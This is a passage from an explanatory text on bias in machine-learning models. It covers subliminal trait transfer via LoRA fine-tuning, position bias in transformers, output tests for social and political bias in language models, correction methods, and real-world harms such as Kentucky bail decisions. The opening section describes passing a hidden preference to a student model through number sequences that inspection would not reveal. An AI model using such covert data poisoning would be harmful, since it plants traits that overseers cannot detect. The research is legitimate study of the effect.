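One model can also write the training data for another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when this happens. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue random sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

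The effect depends on the add-on method mentioned above, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a table of pretrained parameters $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred most strongly at a middle rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

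It also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. The next table shows how often, at rank 8, the student of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves. The two named prompts identified the model as Qwen (its real name) or ChatGPT.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
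|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The highest figure in each column occurs where the test prompt matches the fine-tuning prompt. In the last row, the same set of parameters almost always produced wolves under one prompt and almost never did under another.

The signal was in the data, though anyone who inspected the number sequences for bias would have found nothing. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the effect vanished when training ignored the few digits where the teacher's and the student's predictions differed. But whether the student acquired the bias also depended on the rank, a hyperparameter. These experiments used preferences for animals, trees and bands, so they don't show that a prejudice about people would pass in the same way. The original study also found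 the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI has not published the procedure it uses to fine-tune them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the explanation holds for those models.

### Bias from the architecture

Language models also tend to use information from some parts of a long prompt more than from others. This position bias is one of the clearest cases of a skew that the architecture itself can produce. Nearly all large language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention updates every token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. A rule called the causal mask restricts each token to information from itself and the tokens before it.

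Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this rule favours the beginning of the text. Take a text of three tokens, and suppose that each draws equally on everything it may use. In the first layer, the third token draws one third of its information from each position. In the second layer it does the same, but the second token's representation is by now half made up of the first token, and its own is one third. The first token's share is therefore

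$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 61\%$$

The second token's share is 28% and the third's is 11%. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%, and with more layers it approaches 100%, whatever the text is about.

To test this without position bias in the training data, Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query, and the match was equally likely to be in any position. The trained networks still did better when the match came early, and this advantage grew with the number of layers.

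Real models don't attend only to the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which carry each token's own information past the attention step unchanged. If $A$ contains the attention shares and $\lambda$ is the weight of attention, the shares after one layer are

$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$$

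where $I$ stands for each token keeping its own information. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the three tokens in the example have shares of 32%, 24% and 44% after two layers. The middle token now has the smallest share. Researchers have observed a similar pattern, "lost in the middle", in large models, which often miss information halfway through a long text. Across 30 combinations of models and data sets, the calculation with residual connections came much closer than the attention-only one to the measured influence of each position. The average distance between prediction and measurement fell from 0.62 to 0.09.

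Architecture alone may not explain the dip in the middle. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the dip appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position. Herasimchyk and colleagues took their attention shares from models already trained on ordinary text, so the data may have helped to shape their curves too. The evidence that the preference for early positions comes from architecture is stronger, because that preference appeared after training on data without any position bias.

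Position bias doesn't by itself favour one group over another. But if a lender pasted fifty applications into one prompt in alphabetical order, an applicant's chances could depend on their surname. Surnames are unevenly distributed among ethnic groups, as the Toronto school case showed.

### Testing a model by its answers

Separating the stages requires access to them. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because the models' training data and methods are public. Outsiders don't have this access for many leading models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic did not disclose the models' size, architecture, training data or training methods. Outsiders can still prompt such models and study their answers.

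Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, developed two tests that need nothing else. They first showed that GPT-4 did well on existing tests. For example, when a question about two people gave too little information to answer, it correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information. Their first test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. One prompt, quoted in Jessica (2024), *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, gives the model a list of words such as "home", "wedding" and "management" and asks it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

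In an example with eight positive and eight negative words, GPT-4 assigned all the positive ones to "white" and all the negative ones to "black". In another example, it assigned five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities subjects to girls. In the second test, GPT-4 has to choose between two people. It wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop.

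Bai and colleagues used more than 33,000 prompts to test eight models from 2023 and 2024 for 21 stereotypes, with one test of word associations and one of decisions. They found significant bias for 19 of the stereotypes in each test, though the bias was weaker in the decisions. The larger models generally had stronger word associations. A few results went against the usual stereotype, such as a positive bias towards gay people.

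All eight models had gone through preference training, and Bai and colleagues compare them to people who hold egalitarian views but still have biased associations. The study didn't test the same models before preference training, so it can't show whether that stage hid the associations, weakened them or left them unchanged. The prompts also force a choice between two names, so a model has no neutral answer for a word like "wedding", and a consistent pattern in its choices may reflect how often the words occur together in text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long debated what the human test measures, and that simple models of word co-occurrence produce similar associations. The decision test is less open to this objection because a skewed recommendation could affect someone regardless of its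 cause.

AI companies run output tests too, and political bias has become a regular subject. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
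- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models show about 30% less bias. Neutral questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced a moderate amount, and strongly liberal wording had the largest effect.

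Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares the answers a model gives to paired requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens healthcare. The model is even-handed if its two answers show equal effort. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

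The two tests use different standards. A model that argued each side equally well, but always as its own opinion, could do well in a comparison of paired answers but would lose marks with OpenAI's grader. A third standard is what users perceive. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

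Both companies grade their tests with one of their own language models, so any bias in the grader affects the measurement. To check for this, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This disagreement is about what "even-handed" means, so a larger sample of prompts would not settle it.

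All these scores are for models the companies have since replaced. Testing has continued, and one of the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models covers political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. GPT-4 had nearly passed that benchmark, the one with unanswerable questions, so a good result on it doesn't rule out the associations that Bai and colleagues found.

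### Which model is the final one?

Model bias, in the 2020 definition, is bias in the final model, but for a language model that could mean the pretrained network, the network after fine-tuning and preference training, the same network with a company's system prompt, or the whole product with its filters. The choice affects real products. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, these two Claude models are the same underneath, but Fable has additional classifiers that screen what goes through it. If those classifiers blocked harmless questions about one religion more often than about another, Fable would be biased in a way that Mythos was not, even though the two share every parameter.

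One response is that this makes the concept of model bias more useful, because it leaves the cause open and so suits people who can observe only a model's behaviour. An outsider who finds that a model recommends Ben for management doesn't need to know whether pretraining, fine-tuning or the preference judgements were responsible. On this view, output tests are the part of the 2020 scheme that can still be used when the stages before the final model can't be inspected.

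The opposing view is that a language model has a bias only under a given prompt and in a given use. The wolf experiment supports this, since the same parameters gave 97.9% or 0.9% depending on a sentence about the model's name. The social and political results also change with the prompt. *Inference-Time Reasoning* found that models show less implicit bias on some tests when they reason before answering. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT identified the bias in its own word associations after a follow-up question. Hall and his co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

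This shows that a statement such as "GPT-4 is biased against women" is incomplete, but it doesn't show that bias depends on the prompt alone. Let $f(p, x)$ be the model's answer to case $x$ under instructions $p$. Once the lender has fixed its instructions, it has an ordinary classifier $f_p(x)$, which it can test like any other. If another language model gives a different gap between groups under the same instructions, the difference comes from the model. Any claim of model bias must specify the standard, the population and the use, and a claim about a language model must also specify the instructions and any filters.

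A more general claim requires testing a range of prompts, and the result then depends on the mix. OpenAI tested its models on a set of prompts that included many political questions, some of them written to provoke, and found moderate bias on the emotionally charged ones. When it applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any political bias, partly because few users ask slanted political questions. Both results can be correct for the same model. The traffic estimate measures how often the problem occurs overall, so the first result is more useful for predicting what someone who asks angry questions about immigration will see.

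General claims can still be informative when a pattern persists across many prompts. Bai and colleagues found that most of the stereotypes they identified appeared across varied wordings, and Itzhak and colleagues based each of 30 bias scores on 1,000 test cases. In the second study, a model's parentage helped predict its scores, which would not have happened if bias depended only on the prompt.

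Fixing the instructions is not enough when a model makes a series of decisions and sees the results. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can acquire new social biases through how they explore their options. Suppose a model that recruits staff happens to choose someone from one group first, gets a good report and keeps choosing from that group. It then has little evidence about other groups. The lender that retrained its model on the applicants it had accepted had a similar problem, but a language model can develop this bias without retraining because the earlier results are part of its prompt. A test that presents each case separately would miss the bias, so the tester has to run whole sequences of decisions, each starting from an empty record.

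## Does knowing the source tell us where to correct it?

Suresh and Guttag argue that different sources of bias call for different remedies. More data did not help the colleague with the hiring model, for example, because the problem was in his labels. Conversely, if the problem is in the sample, they say that choosing other labels or changing the training objective may be misguided. Hellström and colleagues argue that a good bias at one stage can offset a bad one at another. For example, annotators might approve a disadvantaged group's loan applications "too often", out of kindness, and so make up for prejudice elsewhere.

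An offset can correct a total without correcting the individual decisions. Suppose prejudiced staff label 100 creditworthy women "do not approve", and kind staff label 100 uncreditworthy women "approve". The share of women approved is then right, but 200 labels are wrong, and a model trained on them will be worse at predicting which women will repay. This is a reason to correct the fault at its source. But Suresh and Guttag don't always recommend correcting one particular stage. When a single model serves groups that need different ones, they suggest either using a model that treats the groups differently or transforming the features so that one model suits both.

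Developers can correct a model before, during or after training. One method from each stage shows what the choice involves.

### Before training: reweighting the data

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examine a widely used method that leaves every record unchanged but makes some count for more in training. The weight of a person in group $g$ with outcome $y$ is

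$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is how often this combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it occurs in the data. Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 borrowers in each of two groups, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B defaulted.

| | Borrowers | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
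| Group A, defaulted | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 |
| Group A, repaid | 1,000 | 1.30 | 1,300 |
| Group B, defaulted | 400 | 1.75 | 700 |
| Group B, repaid | 1,600 | 0.81 | 1,300 |

After weighting, both groups have a default rate of 35%. If the model is a logistic regression that includes group membership and fits the data well, the weights multiply everyone's predicted odds of default by 0.54 in group A and by 2.15 in group B. An applicant with a 30% risk of default would then score 19% in group A and 48% in group B.

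If the records are accurate, these new scores are wrong. Ionescu and colleagues measured the resulting harm in 3,000 simulated data sets with correct labels. In one condition, a 20% minority had a medical condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, where the share of cases missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would think the correction had done no harm.

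The weights harm mainly small groups because they pull each group's rate towards the overall rate, which is close to the larger group's. When the group with more cases was the majority, its rate of missed cases rose by only 2 points.

### During training: adding a constraint

A lender can instead train the most accurate model that meets a fairness condition. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) describes one way to do this, exponentiated gradient reduction, which turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs with different penalties for different errors.

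The earlier model errs on 8% of the men and 16% of the women. If the lender wants equal error rates, the procedure gives more weight to errors on women and less to errors on men, then trains again. If the next model errs on 18% of the men and 10% of the women, the procedure moves the weights back a little and keeps adjusting in this way. The result is a mixture of the models. With just these two, picking either with equal probability for each applicant gives an expected error rate of 13% for both sexes.

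This requires the lender to train repeatedly and accept slightly lower accuracy. Because the choice is random, two identical applicants can also get different decisions.

### After training: a threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the model alone and changes how the lender uses its scores. One of the paper's conditions, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The lender takes a sample with known outcomes and calculates what share of the repayers in each group it would approve at each possible threshold. If a single threshold of 0.2 approves 60% of the repayers in group A and 90% in group B, a threshold of 0.3 for group A and 0.15 for group B might approve 80% in both. Many pairs of thresholds give equal shares, and the lender chooses the pair with the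 lowest cost in bad loans and missed good ones.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because it also requires approving the same share of defaulters in each group. Suppose the best threshold for group A approves 75% of its repayers and 25% of its defaulters. The score works better in group B, so a threshold that approves 25% of its defaulters approves 82% of its repayers, rather than the required 75%. But if a strict threshold approves 60% of group B's repayers and 10% of its defaulters, and a lenient one approves 90% and 40%, using each for a random half of the group's applicants gives the required rates.

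Group B then gets worse decisions than the score allows, and nobody in group A benefits. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender now loses money when its predictions for any group are poor, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group.

The three methods need different information:

| Method | To set it up | For each new applicant | Control over training |
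|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Group and outcome for every training record | The model's usual features | Yes |
| Constraint | Group and outcome for every training record | The model's usual features | Yes, for many runs |
| Group thresholds | Score, group and outcome for a sample | Score and group | No |

The last column often determines where to correct the bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that an outside vendor may retrain a model on its own schedule, or supply only predictions. But group thresholds require knowing every applicant's group, and the law may forbid using it.

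The stages also overlap. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that reweighting can count as a change to the data or as part of the training objective. A record with a weight of 2 adds twice its error to the loss. In the logistic regression example, reweighting also has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 20% after reweighting, it refuses people in group A whose original score was above 32% and people in group B whose original score was above 10%.

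### Is a fairness constraint an inductive bias?

Hellström and colleagues count a constraint as a good inductive bias that reduces a bad model bias, because it shrinks the set of allowed functions from $\Omega$ to

$$\Omega' = \{\, f \in \Omega : P(f(x)\neq y \mid A=0) = P(f(x)\neq y \mid A=1) \,\}$$

where $A$ is the protected attribute. On the population used to define $\Omega'$, the claim is true almost by definition. If model bias means unequal error rates, then removing every function with unequal error rates removes the model bias. It may leave other kinds of model bias in place or make them worse.

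It is less obvious whether the constraint is an inductive bias. Mitchell's definition excludes consistency with the training cases, and requiring equal error rates on those cases may add nothing beyond consistency. For example, all sixteen functions that fit the earlier table of four borrowers, including the missed-payment rule and the steady-job rule, have error rates of zero in every group, so the requirement removes none of them.

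A different constraint can decide between the two rules. Suppose the lender also has applications from 100 men and 100 women whose outcomes it doesn't know. The missed-payment rule would refuse 20 of each, and the steady-job rule would refuse 10 men and 30 women. If the lender requires equal refusal rates for men and women, only the missed-payment rule is acceptable. This requirement is a bias in Mitchell's sense, because it selects one of two rules that fit the training data equally well. But in another town, 30 men and 10 women might have missed a payment, and 20 of each might lack a steady job. The same requirement would then select the steady-job rule.

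Most inductive biases don't depend on the population the way a requirement of equal error rates does. A linear model is still linear when a lender moves to a new town, but a model with equal error rates in one town may have unequal rates in the next. Mitchell's definition is broad enough to include fairness constraints, since the decision to require equal rates doesn't come from the training data. But we can't determine which functions meet such a constraint without a population and, for error rates, correct labels.

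### When a constraint recovers the right model

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that training on biased data with a fairness constraint can recover the model that would be most accurate on unbiased data.

Suppose the best possible model would accept 90 applicants from a disadvantaged group, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would default. If two thirds of the repayers are missing from the data, the lender sees 20 who repaid and 30 who defaulted. A model trained in the ordinary way will refuse all 90. Equal opportunity requires a model to accept the same share of repayers in both groups, so a model that refuses every repayer in this group must also refuse every repayer in the advantaged group. If the advantaged group is large enough, this causes so many errors that the best model the rule allows is the original one, which accepts the 90.

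Blum and Stangl compared several corrections for two faults. In the first, some of the disadvantaged group's records are missing, at a rate that depends on the outcome. In the second, some of that group's good applicants are labeled "bad".

| Correction | Missing records | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best model | Recovers the best model | Recovers the best model |
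| Equalized odds | Recovers the best model | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the best model | Recovers the best model | Fails |

The two constraints succeed only under further conditions, such as a small enough disadvantaged group and not too much randomness in the outcomes. The failures occur because the lender can check a constraint only on the biased data. If good applicants are labeled "bad", the best model appears to approve too many bad applicants from their group, so equalized odds rules it out.

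Reweighting fails when two faults in the data together leave the share of good applicants unchanged. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 60 good and 180 bad applicants, but two thirds of the bad ones are missing from the data and half of the good ones are labelled bad. The data then show 30 good applicants and 90 bad ones, which is still one quarter good, so the weights change nothing. But half of the applicants whom the best model would accept are now labelled bad, so that model makes as many errors on the training data as one that refuses the whole group.

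Here knowing the source clearly helps to choose a remedy, though equal opportunity works for all the faults in the table. The result rests on strong assumptions, including unlimited data, equal base rates and mistakes that affect good applicants at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to other constraints, kinds of bias and sets of models. The general version requires that the most accurate model in the set really is fair, since the constraint, like other inductive biases, helps when what it assumes about the world is true.

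### Corrections that missed the cause

Researchers made an early attempt to correct bias in word embeddings by moving the words for occupations so that each was equally far from "he" and "she", or by removing parts of the text that the embeddings came from. In 2020, Hellström and colleagues warned that bias may remain after either correction and pass to models that use the embeddings. For example, even if "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", it can still be close to other words that people associate with women, and a second model can learn from those.

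A correction can also close a gap by making the model worse for everybody. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on classifiers that recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The existing methods, which included oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties, lowered accuracy for both men and women. They usually looked successful because accuracy fell more for the group that had higher accuracy to begin with. Philosophers and lawyers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making the better-off worse off, but these methods also made the model less accurate for the worse-off group.

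Zietlow and colleagues split the gap in error between groups into noise, estimation bias and variance. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which leaves almost no error in any group for a constraint on training errors to correct. The gap on new images is almost entirely variance. A method can still narrow it by adding noise to training, because this moves the classifier closer to random guessing, which treats all groups equally.

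More varied training pictures address the variance directly. Zietlow and colleagues used a generator to create new faces by blending similar ones. With 10,000 real training pictures, this raised accuracy slightly for the worse-off sex, from 85.7% to 85.9%, and also raised overall accuracy. Yet the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the one approach that helped. When they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute, there was again a trade-off. With 160,000 pictures, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

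*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) also describes levelling down, citing a study of image and language tasks in which corrections harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. When labels are wrong, corrections can instead have little effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tested fairness penalties, adversarial training and feature alignment with all of one group's labels corrupted. All three left the true gap at about 12%, much the same as ordinary training.

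### Is one stage better than the others?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that corrections during training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because they pursue both together. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that two such methods did better than its own method, which corrects the data. It still gives reasons to correct the data, since an organisation can do so before releasing it and the recipients can then use any learning method.

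In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) found the opposite. They tested eight corrections on four data sets, mostly after replacing the training data with artificial records designed to protect privacy. They scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy and no gap between groups. Corrections after training came closer to this ideal than corrections to the data in 72.8% of comparisons, and closer than corrections during training in 79.2%. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that earlier methods have to learn from the distorted records, whereas thresholds applied after training use whatever signal is left in the predictions. The comparison somewhat favours correction after training, because it leaves out the least reliable of the three such methods. The scores also cover only gaps in approval rates and true positive rates, and gaps in accuracy grew on average across all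 the corrections.

Theory doesn't settle the ranking either. Hardt and colleagues prove that applying thresholds to the best possible score gives the most accurate decisions possible under equalized odds. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) cites a 2017 result that post-processing cannot achieve optimal accuracy under equalized odds. The two results are compatible because the first assumes the best possible score, which real classifiers rarely produce.

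Whether a correction helps also depends on the size of the original gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied group-specific thresholds to models in eight settings, including lending and health care. The thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where it had been large, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the model had been nearly fair. All five failures among the large disparities disappeared when the test excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data the model hadn't trained on.

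These comparisons mostly test models against recorded labels, so they can show which correction best closes a measured gap, but not which one leads to the decisions that accurate data would have produced.

### When the diagnosis changes the remedy

The earlier example with two slopes shows how useful a diagnosis can be. With one slope for both groups, the errors were 0.22 for group A and 0.44 for group B. If the lender requires equal errors but keeps one slope, the lowest error it can reach is 0.34 for both groups, whereas adding a second slope removes both errors. Similarly, if a gap comes from too few examples of one group, more data can help that group without harming the other.

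Knowing the source of bias matters even more when the labels are wrong, because a test against those labels may show no gap between groups to correct. The health-care program's errors in predicting cost were already nearly equal across racial groups, so equalising them would have done little for the sicker Black patients it passed over, who benefited only from a new label.

Whether a correction helps or harms can also depend on the source of the disparity. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may detect less often in women from ethnic minorities because they screen fewer of these women. If a minority's recorded rate is low only for this reason, reweighting raises its predicted risk and may correct the error. If its true rate is higher than other women's and the records are accurate, the same reweighting lowers its predicted risk and leaves more women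 without care.

Sometimes the cause of a bias doesn't affect the choice of where to correct it. A company that has decided to invite equal shares of men and women to interview can reach that result at any stage, whatever caused the gap. A lender that buys scores from a vendor can change only how it uses them.

The cause of a disparity affects whether correcting it is justified, but we cannot identify that cause from the scores. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which score, outcome and group have exactly the same statistical relationship. In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature such as the language spoken at home, which indicates the applicant's group but adds no other information about repayment. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between the groups. The same set of group-specific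 thresholds produces equalized odds in both cases. Applying them cancels the use of group membership in the first case, but in the second it means treating equally wealthy people differently because of their group.

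## What does bias in a model tell us about harm and legal liability?

The tests so far compare a model's outputs for different groups. Whether anyone is worse off depends on how people use those outputs, so a model can be biased without harming anyone, or contribute to harm without being biased.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%, and its model overstates that chance by five percentage points for every woman. The error changes the decision only for women whose correct prediction is between 15% and 20%. If none of this year's applicants falls in that range, the model is biased but nobody loses a loan because of it. The same is true if the lender is only trying out the biased model and still makes its decisions with the old one. Applicants can also be harmed when the model passes every test for bias, for example if loan officers overrule its approvals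 mainly for applicants from one group.

The size of a harm also depends on how people use a model's output. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning program to detect errors and fraud in benefit applications. It treated nationality as a risk factor, so people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them pay back large sums. As a result, some families fell into poverty and some parents lost custody of their children. The biased scores alone don't account for this harm. If officials had treated a high score only as a reason to ask for another document, the same model might have caused most families little more than extra paperwork.

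Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm, following a 2017 lecture by the scholar Kate Crawford. An allocative harm occurs when a system leads someone to withhold a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or release from jail. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or fails to recognise a group, even if nobody loses a resource. PULSE caused a representational harm when it turned an image of Barack Obama into one of a white man. One kind can lead to the other, for instance if image searches that show only male chief executives discourage women from applying for senior jobs.

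Allocative harm results from a decision, so a tester can compare decisions between groups. Representational harm can occur as soon as someone sees the model's output, and there may be no correct label to compare that output with. Discrimination law mostly deals with allocation, especially of jobs, credit and housing.

### How Kentucky's judges used a risk score

Bail decisions in Kentucky show how much can happen between a risk score and its effect. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the points system that the state used from March 2011 to predict whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime before trial. It had twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior misdemeanour conviction added two. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the risk level but not the exact score.

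In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring a payment (money bail). The scoring method did not change. In the preceding months, 90% of cases had been low or moderate risk, but judges had forgone money bail in only 32% of them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the line between 13 and 14 points to isolate the effect of the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at the line, and the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, so the recommendation can't explain the whole gap. The gap grew by 6.2 points, compared with a baseline rate of 16%.

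The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusting for the remaining cases could reduce the effect to 4.6 points. The recommendation therefore made lenient decisions roughly 30% to 40% more common in cases near the line.

The scoring had not changed, so a test for bias in the scores would have missed this effect. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only if a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame for a bad outcome.

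A developer also can't assume that human discretion will cancel a model's bias. Kentucky's judges had other information, and the recommendation still changed their decisions. This weakens a common defence of biased models, such as the one Albright recounts from the developer of the health-care program. After Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the program, the developer replied that its recommendation was only one of many pieces of information that doctors used. Doctors may respond differently from judges, since bail decisions often take only minutes.

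Discretion in how a model is used can also add a disparity. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is*, a summary of a Twitter thread by the computer scientist Deborah Raji, uses Albright's research as an example of bias in the context of use. According to the summary, Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

In an earlier draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed it in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about six points came from how judges used the recommendation.

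Most of that difference came from variation between judges. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general, so a statewide disparity can grow even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. This finding is less certain than the overall effect of the recommendation. The link between judges' responses and the race of their defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for rural counties, and the 2025 version omits the racial result from its abstract and conclusion.

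### When a model without group information leaves prejudice in place

A decision-maker's beliefs can reverse the usual advice about which model to use. If a lender follows its model automatically, leaving out group membership ensures that two otherwise identical applicants get the same score. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) prove in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that omitting group membership can fail to ensure equal treatment when a person with false beliefs makes the final decision.

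In their model, the decision-maker starts with a belief about each group and adjusts it after seeing a prediction. Suppose a loan officer thinks that, among applicants with a certain financial record, 40% of group A and 20% of group B will default. The real rates are 30% and 25%, and the groups are the same size. A model without group information predicts 27.5% for everyone, while one with it predicts the real rates. The officer gives equal weight to the prediction and the earlier belief.

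| Who estimates the risk | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Model without group, alone | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0 |
| Model with group, alone | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Officer using the model without group | 38.75% | 18.75% | 20 points |
| Officer using the model with group | 35% | 22.5% | 12.5 points |

The officer had expected an average of 30%. A prediction of 27.5% shows that this was too high, so the officer lowers both estimates by 1.25 points. But the prediction gives no information about the difference between the groups, so the officer's false belief about that difference does not change. Separate predictions for each group partly correct that belief. A test of the models alone would favour the one without group information, even though that model leads to the larger gap in the officer's estimates.

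Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar test-takers. Some saw an average for men and women combined, and others saw an average for the test-taker's gender. Participants who saw the combined average estimated that men did better overall, though women had done better. Among those who saw separate averages, the estimated gender gap was indistinguishable from zero.

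The results are preliminary. Participants seem to have misunderstood how education and age relate to maths ability among men and among women, rather than shown open prejudice by rating women lower than men with the same profile. The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. A loan officer who knows the true default rates but dislikes group A would learn nothing useful from a more detailed prediction.

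### When decisions produce the next data

A feedback loop arises when a model's output affects the data that people later use to train or test it, as when a lender learns only from the applicants it accepts. In predictive policing, the loop can grow unchecked because police find crimes mainly where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains the mechanism.

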